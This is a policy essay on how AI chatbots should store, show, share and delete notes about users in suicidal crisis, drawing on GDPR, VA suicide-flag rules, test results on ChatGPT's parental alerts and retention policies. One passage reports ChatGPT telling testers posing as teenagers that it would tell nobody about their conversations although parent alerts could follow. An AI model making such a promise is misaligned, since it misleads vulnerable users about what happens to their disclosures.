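Under the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their personal data from age 16, though member states may lower this to 13. In Germany, where the age is 16, a company relying on consent would need a parent's approval to keep a note about a 15-year-old's crisis. The same teenager could consent alone in Belgium, where the age is 13. Asking the parent would reveal the crisis, which may be what the teenager fears.

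According to the GDPR's introductory text, parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child. A youth helpline fits this description well, but it is doubtful that a general-purpose chatbot does. In Washington State, a 15-year-old can get outpatient mental health treatment without a parent's consent. It would be strange for the same teenager to have less say over a chatbot's note than over a therapist's, although therapists too may tell a parent when the danger is immediate.

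For teenagers, an advance choice has to involve both the teenager and a parent, whose interests may differ. When the family sets up the account, they could calmly agree on whether the chatbot may keep notes and which adult it should contact. The teenager should also be able to answer some of the questions privately, because a child whose parent is violent can't safely say so in front of that parent.

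### Choosing who else to tell

OpenAI already lets users choose in advance who may be told if they seem to be in crisis. With its Trusted Contact feature, an adult user nominates one other adult (at least 19 in South Korea and 18 elsewhere), who has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send a notification, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The contact receives the general reason and a link to advice on having the conversation, but no transcript.

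If the woman had nominated her sister, an alert to her sister would help her more on Monday than a note that ChatGPT can use only when she returns. It would also resemble a psychiatric directive that names someone to act. Before contacting her sister, ChatGPT tells the woman that it may do so, and she can call her sister first. But she can remove her sister as a contact at any time, including that night. OpenAI has chosen to let her present decision override her earlier one, which protects people who regret their choice of contact but gives up some protection for people in her position.

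Parental alerts do not require this nomination. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and OpenAI may then notify the parent of a serious risk. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests of these alerts before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts and posed as four teenagers disclosing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

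Accounts that testers had used for weeks did somewhat better. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts from 990 prompts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of those prompts called for crisis resources. The alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account produced two alerts from 450 prompts, 251 of which called for crisis resources, and both alerts came within an hour.

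OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. A representative quoted in Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the delay lets the company check the parent's identity so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

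Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, OpenAI is using a kind of memory across conversations to decide when to tell parents, and is most likely to miss a teenager's first disclosure. The evidence for this is suggestive but thin, and the tests are better evidence that alerts were rare than of the reason. The older account received about one alert per 125 serious prompts after the launch. If testers sent 20 such messages on each of 12 new accounts, the same rate would produce about two alerts on average, with roughly a 15% chance of none.

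An alert can also be the wrong response. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, her only surviving parent, and told ChatGPT that he would hurt her if it contacted him. The test counted the lack of an alert as a failure in her case too. A real girl in her position might be much safer if ChatGPT contacted an aunt or a school counselor instead, but only if someone had let her choose that contact.

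None of these choices counts as consent unless users are told truthfully what will happen. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted in Tech Times, said that ChatGPT told testers posing as teenagers that it would not tell anybody about their conversations. OpenAI may break that promise if the account has alerts turned on. A teenager who confided in ChatGPT because of the promise would have good reason to feel tricked if a parent then received an alert.

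### Should there be an off switch?

OpenAI's safety summaries use the arrangement that gives users the least choice, since turning off memory does not turn off their use. A serious argument for this is that a person who has decided to die has more reason than anyone to disable the notes, so an off switch could make them useless when they matter most. The decision might come from a state of mind that passes within hours and that the person would later disown. A note that only leads ChatGPT to ask a kind question is also a very small burden for most users, far smaller than a call to the police would be.

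The case for keeping a note without the user's consent is even stronger when the note concerns harm to others. Few people would let a user who had described a plan to attack a colleague veto the record of it. But that argument rests on the colleague's interests, so OpenAI can't use it to justify keeping a note about someone who has endangered only herself.

The lack of a switch does less about suicide risk than it seems to, because someone determined to avoid the notes can open a new account, use another chatbot or say nothing. It mostly affects people who stay, including the novelist with a mistaken note and the woman whose partner reads her phone. Because they can't refuse, OpenAI owes them better evidence that the notes help than it has published so far. Under the GDPR, even good evidence might not justify the notes without the user's consent or a law that permits them.

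A delayed off switch would address much of the worry about people in crisis. If no note existed, turning the feature off would take effect immediately and last until the user changed it. If a note did exist, the change would take effect when the note expired or after a few days, whichever came first. Someone who had calmly decided against notes would never have one, but a note already stored would not disappear the moment its owner turned the feature off in a crisis. In the EU, this delay would need a specific law under the public-interest exception, because a company relying on consent has to honor a withdrawal. Lawmakers would then have to decide for how many days, and for whom, protection justifies overriding a refusal.

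## Retention, access and deletion: lessons from clinical records

Health services had to decide how long a warning about suicide should last, and who may remove it, long before chatbot companies did. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, has unusually detailed rules on both. Its staff can put a risk flag on a patient's electronic record to warn later readers of a danger such as suicide.

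### Who can set the VA's suicide flag

VA hospitals began using the flag in 2008. The *Blue Ribbon Report* (2008), a review of the department's suicide prevention work, found that VA had not made clear who should get a flag or when staff should remove it. VA later made the flag national and wrote stricter rules. According to VHA's *Directives*, a list kept by the department's health service, the current directive dates from November 2023 and replaced those of 2008 and 2010.

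A clinician who is worried about a patient refers them to the hospital's suicide prevention coordinator, who reviews the case and decides whether to set the flag. *Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* (Hein, Peltzman and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual grounds, which are a verified report of a suicide attempt, serious current suicidal thoughts, or warning signs such as threats of self-harm. The study covered 47,015 patients who received a new flag between 2014 and 2016. About 64% had a documented suicide attempt, a psychiatric admission or both in the month before. Coordinators flagged the rest on other evidence.

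The woman's message on Monday would probably lead to a referral at a VA clinic, but a person would review the case before anyone marked her record. A chatbot that automatically writes notes skips that review, which would keep many of the novelists and worried friends from being marked by mistake.

However, human review is slow. The VA inspector general's *Comprehensive Healthcare Inspection Summary Report* (2022) examined the records of 1,516 flagged patients. The average time from referral to flag was three days, and the longest was 57. At that average, a flag prompted by Monday's message would have appeared on Thursday, perhaps after she had asked about the dog.

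Unlike a chatbot's note, a VA flag also commits staff to providing care. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* lists what the VA tracks: a safety plan within about a week, at least four mental health visits in the first 30 days, further visits in the second and third months, and a case review. Inspectors found that hospitals generally completed the safety plans on time but fell short on the four visits and on following up missed appointments. Even a system with staff, duties and targets struggles to follow up on its warnings.

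### Who can see the flag

The VA's *Patient Record Flags (PRF) User Guide* (2019) reprints the 2010 directive, which acknowledges that a flag stigmatizes the patient and reveals private information to anyone who opens the chart, whether or not they need to know. Staff may therefore use a flag only for a compelling safety reason that outweighs these harms.

The directive recommends access for staff who may be the first to meet a flagged patient, including emergency room receptionists, pharmacists, billing staff and travel clerks. There is some reason to include clerks, since one may be the only person a patient speaks to that day. But most people who tell a doctor they want to die would be surprised to learn that the clerk processing their travel expenses can see the flag.

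VA tried to limit the harm flags could cause by restricting their use. The 2010 directive banned using them for law enforcement or administration, and banned flagging a patient's HIV status because it posed no immediate danger to anyone. Staff had to describe the risk specifically enough for a reader to act on it, without inflammatory labels. They also had to use flags sparingly, because people stop noticing warnings they see too often.

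The same directive required VA hospitals to tell patients about any flag on their record and what it contained, and patients could ask a privacy officer to amend it. *Managing Risk and Care* (2025), an article on the flag system, reports that veterans can still ask to have a flag changed or removed under the current rules.

### When nobody gets round to the review

Staff must review the suicide flag at least every 90 days. *Managing Risk and Care* gives only the general minimum for all VA flags, which is a review every two years. A template that VA (2021) distributed to its hospitals states the 90-day rule and has a field for the next review date.

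In practice, many reviews were late or missing. Hein and colleagues looked at what had happened to each flag after 100 days. Staff had renewed 54% and lifted 4%, and 1% of the patients had died. Staff had recorded no action for the other 41%. Flags lasted 185 days on average, about twice the review period. The inspector general later found overdue reviews too.

A VA flag stays in place if its review is missed. This is defensible in a hospital, where an outdated warning is probably less dangerous than a missing one and the patient gets extra care in the meantime. A chatbot company offers no such care, so it has less justification for keeping a warning that is no longer needed. Its software could instead delete any note that nobody renews.

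Since 2020, before lifting a flag, the VA coordinator has had to consult the people treating the patient, review the record, make sure there is a completed safety plan and document that the risk has fallen. The 2021 template has fields for whether the patient has a current plan for suicide, has harmed themselves recently or is taking part in treatment. Practice could be much looser before these rules. VA OIG's *Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide* (2019) describes a patient in San Diego who died by suicide after staff lifted a flag in 2018 without contacting the patient or the treatment team.

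### Suicide rates after staff set and lift a flag

Hein and colleagues also compared patients' suicide rates, per 100,000 person-years, after staff set a flag and after they lifted one.

| | First month | First 12 months | Risk compared with unflagged patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After staff set a flag | 2,058 | 682 | 21 times |
| After staff lifted a flag | 600 | 408 | 12 times |

The comparison with unflagged patients covers the full 12 months and adjusts for age, sex, race and ethnicity.

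Coordinators were clearly flagging people in unusual danger, but few of those people died by suicide within the year (316 of 47,015, or about 0.7%). The other 99.3% had a warning on their record for a suicide that did not happen in that time, although the care that came with the flag may have kept some of them alive. The study can't show how many, because it had no group of similar patients without flags.

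Staff lift a flag once the acute danger has passed, but for a year afterwards these patients still died by suicide at about 12 times the rate of unflagged patients (second row of the table). This makes it harder to choose an expiry date. Keeping flags longer would warn staff for longer, but Hein and colleagues point out that it could also make them more likely to ignore warnings.

When the VA lifts a flag, it replaces it with something milder. Since 2020, its coordinators have had to send caring messages, of a kind tested in trials, each month for a year afterward. *Evaluation of a centralized caring letters suicide prevention intervention*, an entry in the ISRCTN trial register, describes a randomized study of letters sent at this stage. A chatbot company could similarly delete its note about the woman's crisis and leave her with a safety plan that she controls.

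### Why clinics keep records for years

The clinical record behind a risk flag can remain long after the flag is removed. Under the NHS's code of practice on records, organizations in England should keep mental health records for 20 years after they last see the patient, compared with eight years for most other adult hospital records. In the United States, HIPAA sets no general retention period for medical records, and state laws vary. The American Psychological Association's 2007 guidelines suggest that, where no other rule applies, psychologists keep an adult's full record for seven years after the last session. For a child, they suggest keeping the record until at least three years after the child becomes an adult.

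If the woman had told an NHS crisis team on Monday what she told the chatbot, someone could still read the record 20 years later. Clinics keep records this long for three main reasons, which apply to a chatbot company to different degrees.

The first reason to keep clinical records is treatment. Mental illness often returns, and a psychiatrist meeting a patient in her second crisis will want to know which drug made her worse in the first. A chatbot doesn't prescribe drugs and has no treatment to resume. Knowing what a user said on Monday can improve its reply on Thursday, but the message loses much of its value as evidence within days. Knowledge of what helps users stays useful for longer, but they can supply it themselves.

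Records also make clinicians answerable. An inspector can open a chart and see whether anyone made a safety plan. OpenAI should be answerable too, so someone needs to be able to check whether its notes are accurate and whether ChatGPT uses them well. But inspectors looked at 1,516 charts, not every chart in the system. A company could likewise check a small sample of notes from users who have agreed, with names removed, and delete all other notes on schedule.

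Of the reasons clinics keep records, legal defense applies most directly to a chatbot company. A patient or a bereaved family may sue a clinic, and OpenAI already faces such suits. But anyone might sue one day, so this reason could justify keeping every record indefinitely, and it serves the company more than the user. A company that keeps records for this purpose should make them inaccessible to the model and to the staff who run the product, so that a transcript held for lawyers doesn't affect how the chatbot helps the user write a cover letter.

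### Notes that even the patient cannot read

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, psychotherapy notes are a mental health professional's notes on what was said in a counseling session, kept separate from the patient's main file. Nobody may disclose them without the patient's written authorization, with a few exceptions, such as a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety. HIPAA also doesn't give patients a right to see them.

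A therapist's private file looks like a precedent for a hidden safety note, though not a very good one. HIPAA's definition of that file excludes the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, progress and any medication, so these belong in the ordinary record, where the patient can read them and other clinicians can use them. The private file holds the therapist's working thoughts. A safety summary is closer to the ordinary record because it contains facts meant to affect how the user is treated next.

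Patients can usually read the ordinary record, with exceptions for danger. Under HIPAA, a licensed professional can refuse access that is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, and the patient can ask for a second professional to review the refusal. UK law allows an organization to withhold health data that would be likely to cause serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. An organization that is not a health professional must first get the opinion of one.

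Reading a note about her own crisis could distress the woman, and a chatbot company might give that as a reason to withhold it. But she wrote the words, and in both countries a clinician would have to consider her particular case before withholding them. Software that hides every note from every user doesn't meet that standard.

Crisis lines are a closer comparison, because people contact them without becoming patients. Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit whose volunteers answer text messages, has let people ask for deletion by texting the word "LOOFAH". This requires no account or form, but hardly anyone would guess the word. A chatbot could do better by acting on any sentence that clearly means "forget what I told you on Monday".

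Crisis Text Line also shows why deletion rules need to cover copies with the names removed. It shared such data with Loris, a company it had created to sell customer service software, and stopped in January 2022 after Politico reported the arrangement. People who had texted in a crisis had not expected their words to help train call center staff. Once an organization removes the name from a conversation, it may be unable to find that conversation when the person who wrote it asks for deletion.

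### A hidden note under the GDPR

Even if EU law lets a company store a safety note, the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR lets it keep data that identifies a person only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no number of days, so the company must choose a period and be able to justify it. If the purpose is to reply well during the days after a crisis, the company could easily justify keeping the note for a week, but not for a year.

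Article 15 gives people a right of access, so the woman could ask OpenAI for a copy of her data and ask what it is used for, who has received it and how long the company intends to keep it. A safety summary is data about her even when it records a program's opinion. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, and a note that she "appears suicidal" is a similar judgment. OpenAI could leave the note out of ChatGPT's settings page and still comply, as long as it gave her a copy when she asked.

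This right is weaker than it sounds because a company normally has a month to respond, and a one-week note would be gone by then. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, says in its 2023 guidelines on access that it expects a company that keeps data for less than a month to respond before deleting it. For a one-week note, the only practical way to do this is probably to show the note on a screen.

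Article 16 would also let her have errors corrected, such as a note that mistook a character in her short story for her. Opinions are harder to correct, but she could insist on adding her own statement. While the company checked a disputed note, she could use Article 18 to stop most uses of it. These rights don't help someone who doesn't know the note exists.

Article 17, the right to erasure, would let her have the note deleted once the company no longer needed it, or if she withdrew her consent and the company had no other legal ground for keeping it. The right has exceptions, including one for legal claims, so a company expecting a lawsuit could refuse to erase the note if it could show that it needed that particular data for the claim.

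### What companies delete, and when

A deleted chat usually disappears from the user's screen before the company erases it from its computers. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, except for chats it has already separated from the user's account and anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. It doesn't give a time limit for these exceptions.

The longest retention periods apply to material that most users don't know exists. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the published policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. He found that companies can keep chats for up to three years after the user deletes them if human reviewers have read them, and that safety scores, the numbers a classifier gives to messages or conversations, may persist for seven years.

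| Material | How long the company may keep it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI |
| Temporary ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT safety summaries | A limited time that OpenAI has not published | OpenAI |
| Claude memories in personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, even if the chat is gone | Anthropic |
| Incognito Claude chats in workplace accounts | At least 30 days | Anthropic |
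| Chats that human reviewers have read | Up to three years at the longest | Christakis |
| Safety scores | Up to seven years at the longest | Christakis |

Christakis's figures are the longest he found and don't apply to every company. The seven-year figure matches Anthropic's 2025 policy. Under that policy, if Anthropic flagged a conversation as breaking its usage rules, it could keep the conversation for up to two years and the associated scores for up to seven. Someone who writes about wanting to die hasn't obviously broken any rule, so it is unclear whether the policy would cover a score from Monday.

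If it did, the woman's own words would be deleted within two years, but the risk score a program gave them would be kept for another five. That would be perverse, because the score is the part of the record that becomes least reliable with age and is hardest for her to dispute. A company may want old scores to study trends or spot people who repeatedly misuse its product, but neither purpose requires a named record of suicide risk.

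A user can lengthen these periods without realizing it. Christakis found one service that keeps chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user agrees to help improve its models, although deleting a chat still overrides this. At least two services treat a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as permission to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has refused training in the settings. If she had clicked thumbs-up on Monday because the chatbot's reply was kind, one of those services could have trained on the conversation.

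On work accounts, Anthropic doesn't let an employer view or edit an employee's individual memories in Claude, but standard exports of conversation history include them, and an employer can export incognito chats as well. If the employer turns memory off, the existing entries remain, and the employee can't view or delete them until someone turns it back on. Where an employer has set a retention period, Claude counts it from an entry's last update. That is reasonable for a note about a project, but the period for a note about a crisis should start on the day of the crisis. Otherwise, a passing mention in each new chat could postpone its deletion indefinitely.

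### When a court stops the deletion

OpenAI's exception for legal reasons became important in 2025, during The New York Times's copyright case against the company. The newspaper wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On May 13, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included temporary chats and chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose data OpenAI had agreed not to retain.

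OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, but OpenAI still had to keep much of what it had already saved.

If the woman's Monday chat had taken place in June 2025 and she had deleted it the next morning, OpenAI would still have kept it under the court order, even though she was not a party to the case and had written nothing relevant to it. The order limited the harm by requiring OpenAI only to store the logs, not to publish them. But OpenAI had promised to delete such chats within 30 days, and she could not have stopped it from keeping hers indefinitely.

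A similar order could cover safety notes. Suppose OpenAI wrote 1.2 million notes a week, one for each user in its 2025 estimate, and kept each for a week. OpenAI would hold about 1.2 million notes when the order arrived. The 2025 order stopped deletion for a little over 19 weeks. If the notes concerned different people each week, an order of that length would leave OpenAI with notes on more than 20 million people.

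A short retention period is still worth having, because a court can't order a company to preserve what it deleted last month. But it protects users only until someone persuades a judge to suspend it. A company that wants to make a firmer promise has to store less data, or store it in a form it can't read.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes building that kind of limit into a product. In Sealed Mode, a clearly labeled setting for subjects such as health and wellbeing, a company would not train models on the conversation or use it for advertising. It would keep any personalization within the sealed area, delete data on a strict schedule and let as few people as possible read it. Encryption would enforce some of these limits, so users would not have to rely on the company's word. He doesn't prescribe a design but thinks Sealed Mode could work at scale.

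The idea is appealing for Monday evening because it addresses the mismatch Christakis describes between products that feel private and policies that reserve broad rights for the company. It might also reassure people who would otherwise say nothing.

But Sealed Mode could hide the crisis from the chatbot itself. If the woman wrote to it in the sealed area on Monday and asked about her dog in an ordinary chat on Thursday, the chatbot, by design, would not see Monday's messages and would give her advice on rehoming. She would also have to choose the setting before she started typing, even though she may have opened the app to ask about something else.

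One way round this would be to let her approve a single sentence at the end of the sealed conversation, which the chatbot could carry into other chats for a few days. Everything else would stay sealed. Her phone could hold the encryption key and release the sentence only when she opened a new chat. The company's computers would have to handle the text briefly so that the model could read it, but they wouldn't have to store a readable copy.

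Two of Christakis's smaller recommendations would help even without Sealed Mode. He suggests that companies tell users when their conversations go to human review, or at least keep an access log that users can consult. He also wants separate controls for safety, analytics and training, so that agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to the others. With both, the woman could allow a note for her own safety, refuse everything else and find out whether anyone had read the note.

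### Two complete sets of rules

The choices about content, consent, access and deletion affect one another, so it helps to compare whole sets of rules. The first set below resembles OpenAI's safety summaries, with invented details where the company has published none. The second uses the VA's review date and its practice of telling patients about a flag, but makes deletion the default.

| | Short-lived hidden note | Visible opt-in note |
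|---|---|---|
| Content | What she said, when she said it and any date she named | The same, in words she has approved, plus what helps her |
| Trigger | Software detects an explicit statement about herself | She agrees, either in advance or near the end of Monday's chat |
| Reader | The model, when a new request may bear on the danger | The model on the same condition, and the woman behind a passcode |
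| Lifetime | Seven days from the conversation | 14 days, then a review at which she can renew it |
| Deletion | Automatic, and she can't delete it sooner | Automatic unless she renews it, or whenever she asks |

On Monday evening, the hidden note requires no action from her. It works in a first crisis, before she has made any plans for one, and when she is too distressed to answer a question about settings. But she has no say in it, and the company would struggle to find a legal basis for it in the EU. It also covers everyone the software flags by mistake.

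The chatbot saves a visible note only if the user agrees, so there is no note if she refuses, ignores the question or closes the window before it appears. But asking also prevents mistaken notes, because a novelist who is asked "Would you like me to remember this for a few days?" will usually say no.

In the earlier example, a detector correctly flagged 1,350 users at risk and wrongly flagged 9,985 others, so about 12% of hidden notes would concern someone in danger. Suppose 60% of the people at risk accept a visible note, and only 10% of the others do. There would then be 810 notes about people at risk and about 1,000 about people who were not, which raises the share to 45%. However, 540 people in danger would have no note. Both acceptance rates are guesses, and the comparison depends heavily on the rate for people at risk.

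On Thursday, the chatbot can give advice about the dog and ask her directly how she has been since Monday, whichever note it has. If she named Saturday as the date, both notes still contain it, and the question is urgent.

The hidden note is more likely to go wrong here if she didn't know about it. She may feel watched, and if the software misread her, she can't see what it recorded. With the visible note, the question is less of a surprise because she agreed to the note three days ago. She might also have mentioned her sister in it, which would give the chatbot something better to offer than a helpline number she has already seen. But if she has since decided to die, she can delete the note on Wednesday night, and the chatbot will answer on Thursday as if nothing had happened.

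The seven-day limit covers Thursday, but if she had named a date three weeks away, the hidden note would expire two weeks before it. The company could keep the note until a week after any date she gives, but even that would have been too short in Sophie Rottenberg's case. The review is better suited to such cases because it gives the chatbot a reason to ask how she is when the two weeks are up, although it can only ask if she opens the app.

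Six months later, the hidden note is long gone, so it can't affect the cover letter. This is the note's greatest strength, but it also means the chatbot has no record of the earlier signs if the danger returns.

The visible note will normally have expired too, because she must renew it every two weeks and most people would stop. If she has kept renewing it, the model might wrongly use it in the cover letter. To reduce that risk, the company could let her split the note at the first review, deleting what she said on Monday and keeping only a line such as "When I'm low, ask me whether I've called my sister." That line would do less damage in a job application than the rest of the note.

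Only a passcode protects the visible note in the user's settings, and a controlling partner may demand that passcode. This is a serious weakness compared with a hidden note, which a relative with her laptop can't find. The company could reduce it by letting her hide the note from the screen without turning it off, or by showing the note only after she signs in again.

A lawyer in a custody dispute would probably find no note under either set of rules, unless a court had already suspended deletion. If a visible note survived, it would be in words the user had approved, and it might record what she did to stay safe. The transcript of Monday's conversation would be more useful to the lawyer, because neither set of rules deletes it. When a note expires, the chatbot could ask the user whether she wants to delete that conversation too.
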